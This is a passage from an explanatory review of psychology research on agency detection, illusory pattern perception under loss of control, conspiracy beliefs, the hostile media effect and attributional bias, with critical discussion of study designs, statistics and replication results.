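The evolutionary argument for the device relies on unequal costs, like the earlier case for treating a bump as hostile when it was probably an accident. Suppose a forager hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, and leopards cause five of them. Running from the wind wastes a little energy, which we can count as 1 unit of harm. Ignoring a leopard costs 500 units. A choosy detector notices four of the five leopards and raises 20 false alarms, while a jumpy one notices all five and raises 400:

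Choosy: 1 × 500 + 20 × 1 = 520

Jumpy: 0 × 500 + 400 × 1 = 400

The more sensitive detector makes 400 mistakes and the less sensitive one makes 21, but the 400 mistakes do less harm in total. If foragers inherit their detectors, natural selection should favour the more sensitive one, even though almost 99% of its alarms are false.

This reasoning is valid, but it depends on how much the forager loses from each kind of error. If each needless flight loses 2 units because the forager drops some food, the choosy detector does better, with a total loss of 540 units against 800. The argument also assumes that the forager can't take a second look with little risk or effort. A hunter who keeps seeing animals that aren't there will go hungry. Andersen's *Predictive coding in agency detection*, published online in 2017 and in print in 2019, asks how a detector could be sensitive enough to register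 agents that aren't there and still accurate enough for groups to hunt large game.

Even if missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm, natural selection could produce jumpy behaviour without false beliefs, because the forager, like Mia, can act on a danger that she thinks is unlikely.

The calculation would be the same for rockfalls as for leopards, so it predicts that people over-detect danger of every kind. It does not explain why they would over-detect harmless agents, or why they would wonder what an agent is thinking. Willard and Russell-Wilks point out that a person who has detected a predator should flee, whereas religious people care a great deal about what their gods think and want.

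### Tests with noisy pictures

A bias towards seeing agents should show most clearly when the evidence is poor. In biological-motion tasks, participants watch moving dots and judge whether some of them trace the joints of a walking person. In face-house tasks, they judge whether a degraded picture shows a face or a house. Experimenters can make either task harder by adding visual noise. If people follow a "better safe than sorry" rule, they should report more people and faces as the noise increases.

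Michiel van Elk and colleagues used both tasks in five experiments published in 2016. Andersen reports that they found no general shift towards perceiving agents as the noise increased. Showing participants words about humans before the tasks made agents easier to detect, but showing them words about supernatural agents did not.

Tests of whether believers see more agents than sceptics have given inconsistent results. In the same series, religiosity was linked to agency detection in three of the five experiments. In one earlier study, believers in the paranormal detected more walkers than sceptics did at low and medium levels of noise, but not at high levels, where, under the theory, a difference would be most likely. In another, paranormal and religious believers saw more non-existent faces in objects and scenery. But in a face-house task, paranormal believers were more accurate than sceptics.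 In a virtual reality experiment reported by Dolan (2020) in *VR study shows how easy it is...*, people with stronger beliefs in supernatural agents were no more likely to perceive beings falsely.

These tasks are a fair test of whether the detector is always prone to false alarms, but a less fair test of whether it becomes so only in danger, because participants risk nothing by missing a face on a screen.

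### Tests that induce threat

Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) exposed people to threatening material before asking them to detect agents, and found no effect of threat in five studies. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks, participants in these studies were, if anything, inclined to report no agent when the cues were ambiguous. But the threats were unrelated to the agents in the task, so participants had no particular reason to look out for agents. Nieuwboer and colleagues (2015) and van Elk (2021) did find that threat increased false detections, although their threats were also unrelated to the task.

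In *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) tested the effect of presenting the agents themselves as a threat. They analysed data from 199 Czech and Slovak adults, who each spent five minutes exploring a dark, foggy forest in virtual reality. The researchers told all participants that beings lived there and asked them to press a button whenever they detected one. They told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, and tried to keep the expected number of beings the same. The forest contained no beings, so every press was a false alarm.

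The people who expected hostile beings reported more fear and pressed the button an average of 4.9 times, compared with 3.1 in the neutral group. The difference in presses (d of roughly 0.3) was not statistically significant (p = 0.060).

Szymanek and colleagues conclude that they did not confirm an effect of threat, but their result does not rule one out. Their p-value appears to count differences in both directions, although they had predicted in advance that the hostile group would press more. A test of that prediction alone would give a p-value of about 0.03. They also tested whether the difference was too small to matter and could not show that it was. On the other hand, one participant pressed the button 61 times. The spread of the scores implies that this person was in the hostile group, whose average would have been about 4.4 without them.

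Across both groups, participants who reported more fear pressed more often (a correlation of 0.24). However, they rated their fear after leaving the forest, so detecting beings may have caused the fear.

It is also unclear from their descriptions what a button press measures. Most detections came from sounds, and some people mistook their own virtual footsteps for another being's. Only three reported seeing a figure. The researchers had told participants that the forest was inhabited, so it was reasonable to guess that a nearby noise came from an inhabitant. About 65% of participants pressed the button at least once, but this is weak evidence of how often people perceive agents that aren't there when nobody has told them to expect any.

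### Expectations and poor evidence

Andersen thinks that expectations, rather than a special device, explain most false detections. His account uses predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that says the brain predicts sensory input and corrects itself when the prediction fails. The less reliable the brain takes that input to be, the more it relies on its prior expectations. People should therefore see agents that aren't there when they strongly expect agents and the evidence is poor. For example, if your shoe bumps into something at night, you will probably take it for a snake if you are in a snake pit and for a stone if you are in a quarry.

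This explains why noise did not make participants see more faces. When a picture is so noisy that a face and a house would account for it equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. Half the pictures in the task are faces, so the prior is 50%, and participants should say "face" about half the time however much noise there is. A device biased towards agents should push that figure above 50%.

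Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues tested the role of expectations in *Agency detection in predictive minds* (2019), the virtual forest study that Szymanek and colleagues later adapted. They led some participants to think they were likely to meet a being and others to think they were unlikely to. The first group was much more likely to make false detections. Less reliable sensory conditions also increased false detections, as the account predicts.

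Szymanek, Homan and colleagues (2024) asked people to detect voices in noisy recordings and found no general tendency to hear too many. Participants who expected many voices heard some that weren't there, while those who expected few missed some real ones. If the mechanism for detecting agents evolved to avoid misses, it is hard to see why an instruction alone would cause them.

Andersen also applies his account to the so-called God helmet. The neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed that its weak magnetic fields could make 80% of people sense a presence while they were cut off from most sights and sounds. Granqvist and colleagues borrowed the equipment and tested it without telling participants or experimenters whether it was on. Unusual experiences were just as common with the helmet off, and more suggestible people had more of them. Persinger objected that the team had used the wrong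 equipment and too short an exposure, but the team disputed both points. A Danish team later used a sham helmet and told people that it would make them feel a presence. Some did, especially those who were already spiritists, so strong expectations and a lack of sensory evidence were apparently enough to produce the feeling.

None of this rules out a detection device, because expectations could also influence how such a device works. Barrett himself allowed for the effects of personal history and context. Andersen proposes a more direct test, in which some people look for agents and others for tumbleweed in a virtual landscape that contains neither. If expectation causes the false sightings, fog should increase them in both groups, whereas if a device for detecting agents causes them, fog should not make people see more tumbleweed.

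Andersen also reverses the usual explanation of religious experience by arguing that belief produces the experience. Religious teachings tell people where they might meet a spirit, and many practices limit what people can sense, for example by having them close their eyes or gather in the dark. Believers may then sense the spirit they expected, which strengthens their belief.

### Replies from defenders of the theory

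Guthrie responded that the experiments Andersen cites mostly tested whether believers differ from sceptics, not whether everyone interprets things as agents by default. He maintains that massive evidence from many disciplines supports such a default. He also thinks people's sensitivity to agents is about right, not too high, because guessing that an agent is present can bring a large benefit if correct and does little harm if wrong.

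That last point fits the leopard calculation, in which the better detector raises more false alarms. But such a detector should still have biased people towards seeing faces in the noisy pictures, whatever those experiments were originally for. Andersen also replies that people mistake paper for plastic and cats for cushions. To establish a bias, Guthrie would have to show that mistakes about agents are unusually common, and a collection of examples, however large, cannot show that.

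Maij and van Elk accept much of Andersen's account but suggest that some expectations are innate. Babies quickly learn to associate snakes with fear, and people acquire fears of animals and heights more easily than fears of cars or handguns. The brain might therefore start with a higher prior for agents and still reason in the way Andersen describes. Maij and van Elk add that the usual tasks measure deliberate judgments, while an evolved bias might affect only automatic reactions, such as sweating or backing away.

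This is the most plausible defence of the theory, but it supports a much weaker claim than the original. Andersen notes that researchers still dispute the evidence for a readiness to fear snakes, and even if people have one, it isn't a general readiness to see agents. If the bias appears only in automatic reactions, it also can't easily explain conscious encounters with spirits, which the theory was meant to explain.

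Sasaki and Cohen (2017), in *Explaining agency detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model*, defend a specialised mechanism on other grounds. They argue that any object fits endless descriptions (it weighs more than I do, it costs less than ten dollars), so something must make "it might be an agent" come to mind so quickly. They also argue that if people learned as Andersen says, they would stop detecting supernatural agents because they never meet one.

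Andersen answers that darkness and fog hide the evidence that would correct a mistake, so people can repeat it indefinitely. He thinks people can easily learn to recognise agents because agents, unlike other objects, move by themselves. Sasaki and Cohen may still be right that people need some special readiness to consider agents. This readiness would explain how people can detect agents quickly, but it would not show that people over-detect them.

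### Minds as explanations

Guthrie's objection to Andersen's account is that if false alarms come from expectations, the theory no longer explains where the expectations came from. People may believe in spirits because others taught them to, but somebody had to believe first, and similar beliefs exist all over the world.

Willard and Russell-Wilks agree that this needs explaining but think that agency detection is the wrong explanation. They write that HADD has gained no empirical support in almost 30 years. This is slightly too strong, given the two sets of experiments in which threat increased false detections, but it fairly describes the search for a general bias towards agents.

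They propose that supernatural beliefs begin with a wish to explain something important, such as a drought or an illness. When people can't find a simpler cause, they turn to a familiar one, a mind with thoughts and desires. An angry storm is easier to understand than a merely violent one, and people have some idea what to do about it because they know how to placate an angry person. Over generations, people work out what they think the storm wants and build rituals and rules around it. The next section discusses the related idea that people see agents and patterns when they lack control.

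Their best illustration comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who worked among the Azande of central Africa. When a granary collapsed on some people, the Azande blamed witchcraft, though nobody had mistaken a shape or a sound for a witch. Evans-Pritchard explained that termites had eaten through the supports, but the Azande already knew that. They wanted to know why the granary had fallen at that moment and on those people, which the termite damage could not explain.

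This account explains some facts better than HADD does. Many gods have no body to see, and people attribute minds to the weather without thinking that it looks like a person. The account also predicts that people will rely less on supernatural explanations when they accept other ones. In China, for instance, rainmaking rituals declined as people adopted scientific explanations of rain.

Willard and Russell-Wilks also claim that reasoning about minds is slow and effortful, whereas HADD is supposed to work automatically. They cite evidence that thinking about other people's beliefs takes attention away from other tasks. But they also suggest that people identify supernatural agents partly by seeing purpose in nature, and they cite studies in which adults did this more when distraction or mental impairment stopped them from overriding the tendency. That looks more like Rosset's automatic first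 answer than like careful reasoning. Perhaps the sense of purpose arises automatically and only working out whose purpose it is takes effort, but then part of the process they describe would be automatic.

Most of the support for Willard and Russell-Wilks's theory comes from anthropology, history and studies of when people attribute minds to objects, rather than from experiments in which new supernatural beliefs form. A direct test could give people an unexplained event and vary how much it matters, whether a mechanical explanation is available, and whether they are doing another task at the same time. If the theory is right, people should mention minds most often when the event matters and they have no mechanical explanation, and less often when they are doing another task.

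## Loss of control, false patterns and conspiracy beliefs

People may see a mind behind a drought partly because unexplained events make them feel helpless. Whitson and Galinsky (2008) tested a general version of this idea in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*. They proposed that people who lack control look for patterns to make up for it, and so find some that aren't there. They define an illusory pattern as any meaningful connection that someone sees between random or unrelated things, such as a picture in television static, a lucky shirt or an imaginary plot.

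### The original experiments

Whitson and Galinsky ran six experiments and reduced people's sense of control in three ways. In two experiments, participants tried to identify concepts and received random feedback, so nothing they did could improve their results. In three, they recalled a situation in which they had no control. In the other, they read that the stock market was volatile.

For the visual test, participants looked at 24 grainy pictures and said whether each contained an image. The researchers had used software to remove the image from 12 of them. To measure superstition, they asked participants questions such as whether knocking on wood before a meeting was connected with getting an idea approved there. They also told stories in which several people might have coordinated. Mind Hacks' *Feeling out of control sparks magical thinking* (2008) describes one in which the owners of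 three construction companies stay at the same bed and breakfast one weekend, and all three companies then raise their prices.

The first experiment, with 29 people, found that random feedback increased people's stated need for structure. The other five gave these averages:

| Method of reducing control | People | Measure | Low control | Comparison | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feedback | 36 | Images seen in 12 empty pictures | 5.2 | 3.5 | 0.09 |
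| Recalled lack of control | 41 | Superstitious connection | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| Recalled threat without control | 25 | Images seen in 10 pictures of random dots | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Recalled threat without control | 25 | Suspicion of a plot | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| Volatile stock market | 44 | Bad reports remembered about a company (true number: 4) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| Recalled lack of control | 50 | Images seen in 12 empty pictures | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
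| Recalled lack of control | 50 | Suspicion of a plot | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.04 |

In the first row, people with low control reported images in 43% of the empty pictures (false alarms), compared with 29% for the others. Nearly everyone saw the images that were really there, so the test can't show whether losing control also helps people find faint images, as it would if it lowered their threshold for saying "yes".

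The stock market result may have little to do with control. Participants read half as many reports about one company as about another, with the same proportion of bad news for each. When the market was volatile, 25% chose to invest in the company with fewer reports, compared with 58% when the market was stable. The volatile-market group also remembered more bad news about that company than they had read. An investor who expects trouble has good reason to avoid the company she knows less about, and may pay more attention to bad news about it.

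Whitson and Galinsky acknowledge that their samples were very small, but argue that only large effects can reach significance in such samples and that their results were consistent. That consistency is a reason for doubt. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, calculate that if the true effect were of average size for psychology (a d of about 0.4), one of these experiments had only a 17% chance of detecting it. If all six had that chance, the probability that at least five would find a significant effect is less than 1 in 1,000. The p-values are also suspiciously alike. Even if each test had a 50% chance of finding a significant effect, more than half of the significant results should have p-values below 0.01, but none in the six experiments is below 0.02.

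Their best evidence is an additional experiment, described in a footnote, in which 86 people read the conspiracy stories. Those who had recalled a lack of control were more suspicious (p = 0.002, d of about 0.7). They were equally suspicious whether the possible plot affected them or somebody else.

### Compensatory control and the cost of errors

Whitson and Galinsky favour an explanation called compensatory control. Feeling powerless is unpleasant, and seeing a pattern makes the world seem predictable again. Even believing in an enemy can have this effect. A customer who believes the three builders fixed their prices at least has an explanation for paying more and knows whom to watch next time, which she wouldn't if she thought the prices were a coincidence. Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024), in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, cite evidence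 that people exaggerate their enemies' influence when they feel less in control.

This claim differs from the leopard argument, which Maij, van Schie and van Elk tested by inducing threat. In that argument, false alarms are useful because they make the forager run. He should be jumpy wherever a miss would be dangerous, however much control he feels he has over his life. In compensatory control, the belief itself helps by making the person feel better. Somebody who feels powerless should therefore see more patterns even where missing one would do no harm, as with pictures in static. Anything else that makes her feel better should reduce the effect.

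Whitson and Galinsky tested both implications. In one experiment, all participants recalled a threatening event, and those who recalled one they couldn't control saw more patterns than the others. Raters found no significant difference in how threatening the two sets of events were, but with 25 participants, they could easily have missed one.

In the last experiment, some participants who had recalled a lack of control then answered questions about their most important value, a standard way of making people feel secure. They saw images in an average of 3.2 of the empty pictures, about the same as people who had recalled nothing. Those who answered questions about an unimportant value saw images in 5.4. This fits compensatory control better than an explanation based on how harmful different errors are, because thinking about one's values doesn't make a missed danger less harmful. But the result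 is significant only when the two low-scoring groups are combined and compared with the third. An ordinary test for any difference among the three groups gives p-values of 0.09 for the images and 0.13 for the conspiracy stories.

Stojanov and colleagues also doubt that a conspiracy theory gives much comfort, because it implies that malevolent people are in charge and that familiar institutions are a sham. Someone who wants the world to seem orderly could more easily turn to God, science or the government.

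### Attempts to repeat the results

Van Elk and Lodder reported seven experiments in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018). They measured magical thinking in three of them, agent detection in two, and conspiracy beliefs and paranormal beliefs in one each. Overall, reducing people's sense of control had no effect on any of these, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of an effect. They also repeated an earlier meta-analysis of control experiments and found strong evidence of publication bias and a relatively small effect.

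Stojanov and colleagues studied conspiracy beliefs in six online experiments, each analysing data from 192 to 501 people. In most of them, some participants wrote about a time when they had no control and others about last night's dinner. All then rated either general statements, such as that powerful groups secretly control major events, or specific conspiracy theories. Recalling a lack of control made no significant difference to their ratings in any experiment. Pooling five of the experiments gave a d of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.13), where a negative value means less belief after recalling a lack of control.

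Two of these experiments tested compensatory control more directly. If people want somebody to be in charge, losing control should mainly increase belief in theories in which somebody is. One experiment therefore paired theories of this kind with others that a separate group of people had found equally believable. For example, it paired the theory that Russia started the hippie movement to weaken American values with the theory that Russia secretly sent people into space before Yuri Gagarin and they died there. Losing control did not increase belief in either kind. In the other experiment, participants first read about the US government's competent response to Hurricane Irma or its incompetent response to Hurricane Katrina. Those who had lost control should have needed conspiracy theories more when the government seemed incompetent, but there was no reliable sign of this.

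*Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 45 effect sizes from 23 studies, including the six just described. It found no significant overall effect (d = −0.05). The result did not depend on how researchers reduced control, whom they recruited or whether the comparison group had recalled being in control. The predicted effect was more likely to appear when researchers asked about specific conspiracy theories than about general claims. Even so, in the online experiment that used 15 specific theories, people who had recalled a lack of control averaged 3.27 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.31 for the others.

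These results make a large effect on conspiracy theories very unlikely. They are weaker evidence about the construction companies, because suspecting three builders of fixing their prices is an ordinary judgment about intent, which may well be correct, while believing that a secret group runs the world involves much more. Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024) report in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* that most of the replication attempts changed either the method of reducing control or the outcome. Their list, which isn't exhaustive, includes no exact repetition of Whitson and Galinsky's experiments. A large study using the original stories would be more useful than another study about secret world governments.

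### What the memory task changes

Van Elk and Lodder suspected that recalling a helpless moment might not effectively change how much control people feel. Bukowski and colleagues examined this by reading what 627 students had written when asked to recall an event. Of those who wrote about lacking control, 34% described trying to change the situation and 21% gave the story a happy ending, so some of them may have finished the task feeling capable.

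They then compared several versions of the task in 506 Polish adults. Whitson and Galinsky's version did reduce people's general sense of control over their lives, but it also worsened their mood by about half a standard deviation and left them more tired than people who recalled being in control.

The task can lower mood as well as control, which is a bigger problem for the positive findings than for the null ones. If people see more patterns after the task, the cause might be a bad mood rather than a lack of control. *Lacking Control* (2011) supports that possibility. In its two experiments, people who lacked control in bad circumstances saw more illusory patterns, but people who lacked control in good circumstances saw far fewer images than those with full control. If the task lowers both mood and control but conspiracy beliefs don't change, neither seems to have had much influence on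 them.

Another version of the task asks people for a *positive* event that they did not control, which avoids the problem of mood. Researchers had used it to argue that losing control strengthens belief in a controlling God. Aaron Kay, who led that research, joined Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues in trying to repeat it in two countries. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2018) reports that they found no such effect. But in the Polish experiment, this version of the task didn't lower people's general sense of control, so the failure is weak evidence about what happens when people really lose it.

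### Feeling powerless in ordinary life

People who feel less in control tend to believe more in conspiracies. In the two online experiments where Stojanov and colleagues measured both, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.22, so sense of control accounts for about 5% of the variation in belief.

The experiments and the correlations conflict less than they seem to. In the first online experiment, the memory task lowered people's sense of control by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with recalling dinner. If the correlation of −0.24 were entirely causal, conspiracy belief should have risen by 0.6 × 0.24, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The upper limit of the pooled estimate was 0.13, which only narrowly excludes a rise of that size. The online experiments therefore firmly rule out effects as large as the 0.7 in Whitson and Galinsky's footnote, but not a small effect that builds up over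 years of feeling powerless.

The correlation has other explanations too. Stress or anxiety could make people feel both powerless and suspicious. Believing in conspiracies could also make people feel powerless, and Stojanov and colleagues cite an experiment in which reading conspiracy theories about vaccines had this effect. People with little power may also have been misled by officials more often, in which case some of their distrust is accurate.

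Albath and colleagues followed 50,339 New Zealanders over three annual surveys and compared each person with their own usual level to remove the influence of stable differences in personality or income. When people felt less in control than usual, they believed slightly more in conspiracies a year later (a standardised path of −0.04), and when they believed in conspiracies more than usual, they felt slightly less in control a year later (−0.05). Both effects are tiny, although Albath and colleagues note that an effect of 0.03 already counts as small in this kind of analysis.

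The second path is hard to reconcile with compensatory control, according to which the belief should restore a sense of control. The survey can't rule out a brief benefit, though, because any relief might fade within a year. The questions also overlap. One item on control was "Other people have too much power or control over important parts of my life", and the only item on conspiracies was about authorities hiding the truth. Most of the surveys took place during the pandemic, when a new restriction could have changed a person's answers to both.

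Real crises threaten people's control more than a writing task can. Van Prooijen and Acker (2015), in *The Influence of Control on Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, found that a societal threat Americans had experienced predicted belief in a range of conspiracy theories. Stojanov (2020), in the doctoral thesis *Conspiracy theory beliefs*, studied two other crises. During the dispute over Macedonia's change of name, opponents of the change believed more in conspiracies than supporters did, but they may have opposed it because they already distrusted the people behind it.

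After a series of tornadoes in North America, people who had suffered more felt less in control, and those who felt less in control believed more in conspiracies, but only in ones related to the threat. Stojanov tentatively concludes that losing control can lead to conspiracy beliefs when the threat is extreme and a theory offers a relevant explanation. This is much narrower than the original claim that losing control in one part of life makes people see patterns everywhere. It is also harder to distinguish from the effect of how harmful a mistake would be, since someone whose home a tornado has just damaged has good reason to take any possible cause of tornadoes seriously.

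Recent experiments on disease have the same problem, because a frightening virus is both dangerous and uncontrollable. In *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs*, Mao, Zeng and colleagues used the threat of monkeypox in an experiment with 199 people in China. They report that a greater readiness to detect agents helped explain the link between feeling threatened and believing in conspiracies by other groups. Separating the two explanations would require a danger that some participants could control and others could not.

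## Blaming other groups and seeing neutral news as hostile

Many conspiracy theories accuse a rival group of plotting, and people often suspect journalists of helping their rivals. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper tested whether two opposed groups would each see the same news reports as biased against them.

In September 1982, Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps in Beirut, shortly after Israeli forces had moved into the west of the city. People disagreed bitterly about how far Israel was to blame. Over the next few weeks, the researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. The pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility on average, and the pro-Arab students 57%. All of them watched the same 36 minutes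 of American network news about the massacre and then answered questions about it:

| Judgment of the news reports | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Standards applied to Israel (1 = higher than for other countries, 7 = lower) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Favourable references to Israel | 16% | 19% | 42% |
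| Unfavourable references to Israel | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Each side thought that the reports favoured the other side and that the editors personally disagreed with its views. Psychologists now call this the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views on an issue to see balanced coverage as biased against their side.

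The two sides can't both be right about the direction of the bias, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong, because the researchers did not analyse the content of the reports. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question. Vallone and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that the pro-Israeli students were right. Americans generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have done so too. Also, the neutral students who knew most about the conflict gave answers about midway between the two sides.

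### Why balanced news looks slanted

The finding that people see mixed news as hostile seems to contradict an earlier experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in which people took mixed evidence as support for their views. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, which had conflicting results. Each side accepted the study that favored its position, found fault with the other study and ended up more convinced.

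Vallone and colleagues argue that the same habit produces both results. Someone who accepts evidence for her side and looks for flaws in the rest will come to believe that nearly all the good evidence favours it. If she thinks the proportion is 80%, a report that divides its time equally will seem to give her side 30 percentage points too little. An opponent who thinks that 80% of the good evidence favours his side will feel equally cheated. Both see that the report was evenly split, but each thinks a fair report would have given their own side more time.

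The other proposed explanation is that partisans notice or remember different content. The students' estimates of favourable and unfavourable references support this, although they may have meant different things by "favourable". Vallone and colleagues put more weight on the students' predictions about neutral viewers. Both groups expected the reports to turn neutral viewers against their side, even though partisans would presumably like to believe that an open-minded viewer would end up agreeing with them.

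The researchers tested whether the standard of fairness also mattered by comparing pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students while statistically controlling for the content they reported. The two sides still differed in how much bias they perceived, and the test statistic implies that a student's side explained about a quarter of the remaining variation. The researchers conclude that both explanations are correct.

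That conclusion is plausible, but the test is less decisive than they suggest. A few percentages estimated after half an hour of television record only crudely what a viewer noticed, so holding them constant removes only part of any difference in what the two sides saw. The estimates may also result from feeling mistreated. A student who is already angry about the coverage might guess that most of the references were unfavourable without remembering many of them.

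Students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 among the pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among the pro-Arab ones). This fits the idea of different standards, because a well-informed viewer can think of more facts that the report left out. But these students also tended to care more about the conflict, and the experiment could not fully separate the effects of knowledge from those of feeling.

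### How large the effect is and when it appears

The Beirut experiment found an unusually large effect. In a master's thesis, *The Hostile Media Effect*, Krismer (2020) calculates that the two sides' ratings of bias differed by 2.24 standard deviations. If we picked one student from each side at random, the pro-Arab student would rate the coverage as more favourable to Israel than the other would about 94% of the time.

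Vallone and colleagues had got weaker results with American politics before they looked for a topic that would produce a strong reaction. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, they telephoned 160 voters, and 66% said the media had been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% said it was against their own candidate. After the election, they asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see bias against their side. Few of these people still had strong feelings about the candidates.

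Hansen and Kim's meta-analysis (2011) of 34 studies found an average correlation of 0.296, or a d of about 0.62. Krismer considers their statistical methods weak and some of their studies unsuitable, because when a survey asks about the media in general, there is no way to check that the coverage people had in mind was balanced. His own meta-analysis included only studies in which two opposed groups judged the same material on a scale that recorded the direction of bias. The average over 46 effect sizes from 23 studies was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93), close to the earlier figure. With a difference of that size, two randomly chosen opponents would disagree in the predicted direction about 68% of the time.

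Krismer found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, but the estimates ranged from −0.49 to 2.24, and most of the variation came from differences between studies. The effect also appeared to shrink by about 0.06 for each later year of publication. The Beirut experiment may account for much of this trend, because it had the largest effect and came 16 years before the next study in the analysis.

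The evidence on involvement is inconsistent. Hansen and Kim found a larger effect among people more involved in the issue, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.045). They usually counted members of interest groups as highly involved and random samples as less involved, although a randomly chosen person may care a great deal about abortion or taxes. Krismer compared studies that excluded people with moderate views with studies that did not. The effect was, if anything, smaller in the first group (0.62 against 0.83), but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. The failed experiments with Carter and Reagan supporters are a reason to think that people must care somewhat to see neutral news as hostile, but it is still unclear how much more hostility they see when they care intensely.

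The source of a message may matter too. Krismer reports that Gunther and Schmitt (2004) varied whether people thought the material would reach a large audience, as a newspaper article does, or a small one, as a student's essay does. The effect was 0.81 with the large audience and 0.12 with the small one. Across his whole sample, Krismer found an average effect of about 0.71 for material with a wide reach and 0.30 for the rest, but the difference was no longer significant after he corrected for testing several explanations (p = 0.07).

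One possible reason is that people worry about an article's influence on others, and a student's essay will influence hardly anyone. But a student and a journalist also differ in their authority and their supposed political motives. An experiment could separate the effect of audience size from the effect of who wrote the piece by telling some readers that a famous journalist wrote it for a few friends, and others that it was a student's essay that had appeared on a front page.

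### News credited to a machine

If people see neutral news as hostile because they suspect the journalist of taking sides, they should see less hostility when they think a machine wrote the article. This prediction assumes that people use what the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are objective and have no ideology.

Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, tested the idea on 820 Americans in 2023. Each read an article about the weather or the stock market, credited to either a human reporter, Blake Campbell, or an "algorithm reporter". Some versions gave only data, while others added a contentious interpretation, such as that high temperatures were evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies had helped the market. Each version's text was the same under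 both bylines.

On a seven-point scale, readers rated the article's bias at 3.11 when they thought an algorithm had written it and 3.22 when they thought a person had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found the article slightly more trustworthy and authentic when they thought a person had written it. Many readers hadn't noticed the byline. Unless the instructions mentioned the author, at most 53% could say afterwards who had written the article.

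The readers also believed less in the objectivity of machines than the theory requires. When asked whether a story written by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias, they answered 2.89 out of 7 on average, which leans toward disagreement.

Other experiments have had different results. Waddell describes one by Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2023), in which crediting news about abortion to a machine made readers see less hostile bias, apparently because they thought the source was less biased. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, readers trusted human journalists more but thought AI journalists were less biased. Waddell's study was larger than most, but it measured only how biased readers thought the article was, not which side they thought it favoured, so it isn't a direct test of the hostile media effect. A machine byline may reduce suspicion on some topics, but it is unlikely to have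 much effect if readers don't notice it.

### Character and circumstance

People also interpret the conduct of rival groups without a journalist in between. Hastorf and Cantril (1954) showed Princeton and Dartmouth supporters a film of a rough football game between their teams. According to Vallone and colleagues' summary, Princeton supporters saw repeated brutality by Dartmouth and occasional retaliation by their own team, while Dartmouth supporters saw brutal provocation by Princeton and measured responses by their own team.

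In 1979, the social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew proposed that prejudiced people explain behaviour in a way that protects their low opinion of another group. He called this the ultimate attribution error. When someone from that group does something bad, they blame his character, but they put his good acts down to luck, unusual effort or the situation, or treat him as an exception. They credit their own group's good acts to character and make excuses for its bad ones.

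His main example came from Taylor and Jaggi (1974), who asked 30 Hindu office clerks in southern India to imagine other people treating them well or badly. In one story, a Hindu or Muslim shopkeeper either cheated them or was generous, and the clerks chose from a list of reasons for what he did. They tended to explain a Hindu's kindness by his character and his unkindness by circumstances. For Muslims, the pattern was broadly the reverse.

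The study was small and included no Muslims, so it could not show whether both groups would favour themselves. When Hewstone and Ward (1985) used similar stories with Malays and Chinese people in Malaysia and Singapore, the Malays favoured their own group but the Chinese participants did not. In Malaysia, the Chinese participants tended to explain the behaviour of Malays more kindly than that of other Chinese people.

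Hewstone (1990) reviewed the research and found only limited support for Pettigrew's theory. People did tend to attribute good acts to character more when the person belonged to their own group, and to explain away outsiders' successes as luck, effort or an easy task. But individual studies often showed only part of this pattern. The groups' status and the relations between them probably matter too, because a universal bias in favour of one's own group would not produce exceptions like the one in Malaysia.

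Whether this way of explaining behaviour is an error depends on the facts, as it did for Sam and Mia. Suppose Mia believes that 30% of the pupils at a rival school are kind, and one of them returns her lost purse. If kind pupils would do this 80% of the time and unkind pupils 20% of the time, her belief that this boy is kind should rise from 30% to 63%:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

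But if a teacher was watching, so that any pupil would have returned it, she learns nothing about his character from the act and her belief should stay at 30%. She may well be right to conclude this once. If she explains away every kind act like this, however, no amount of kindness can change her mind, even if 30% was wrong.

### Explaining violence by love or hate

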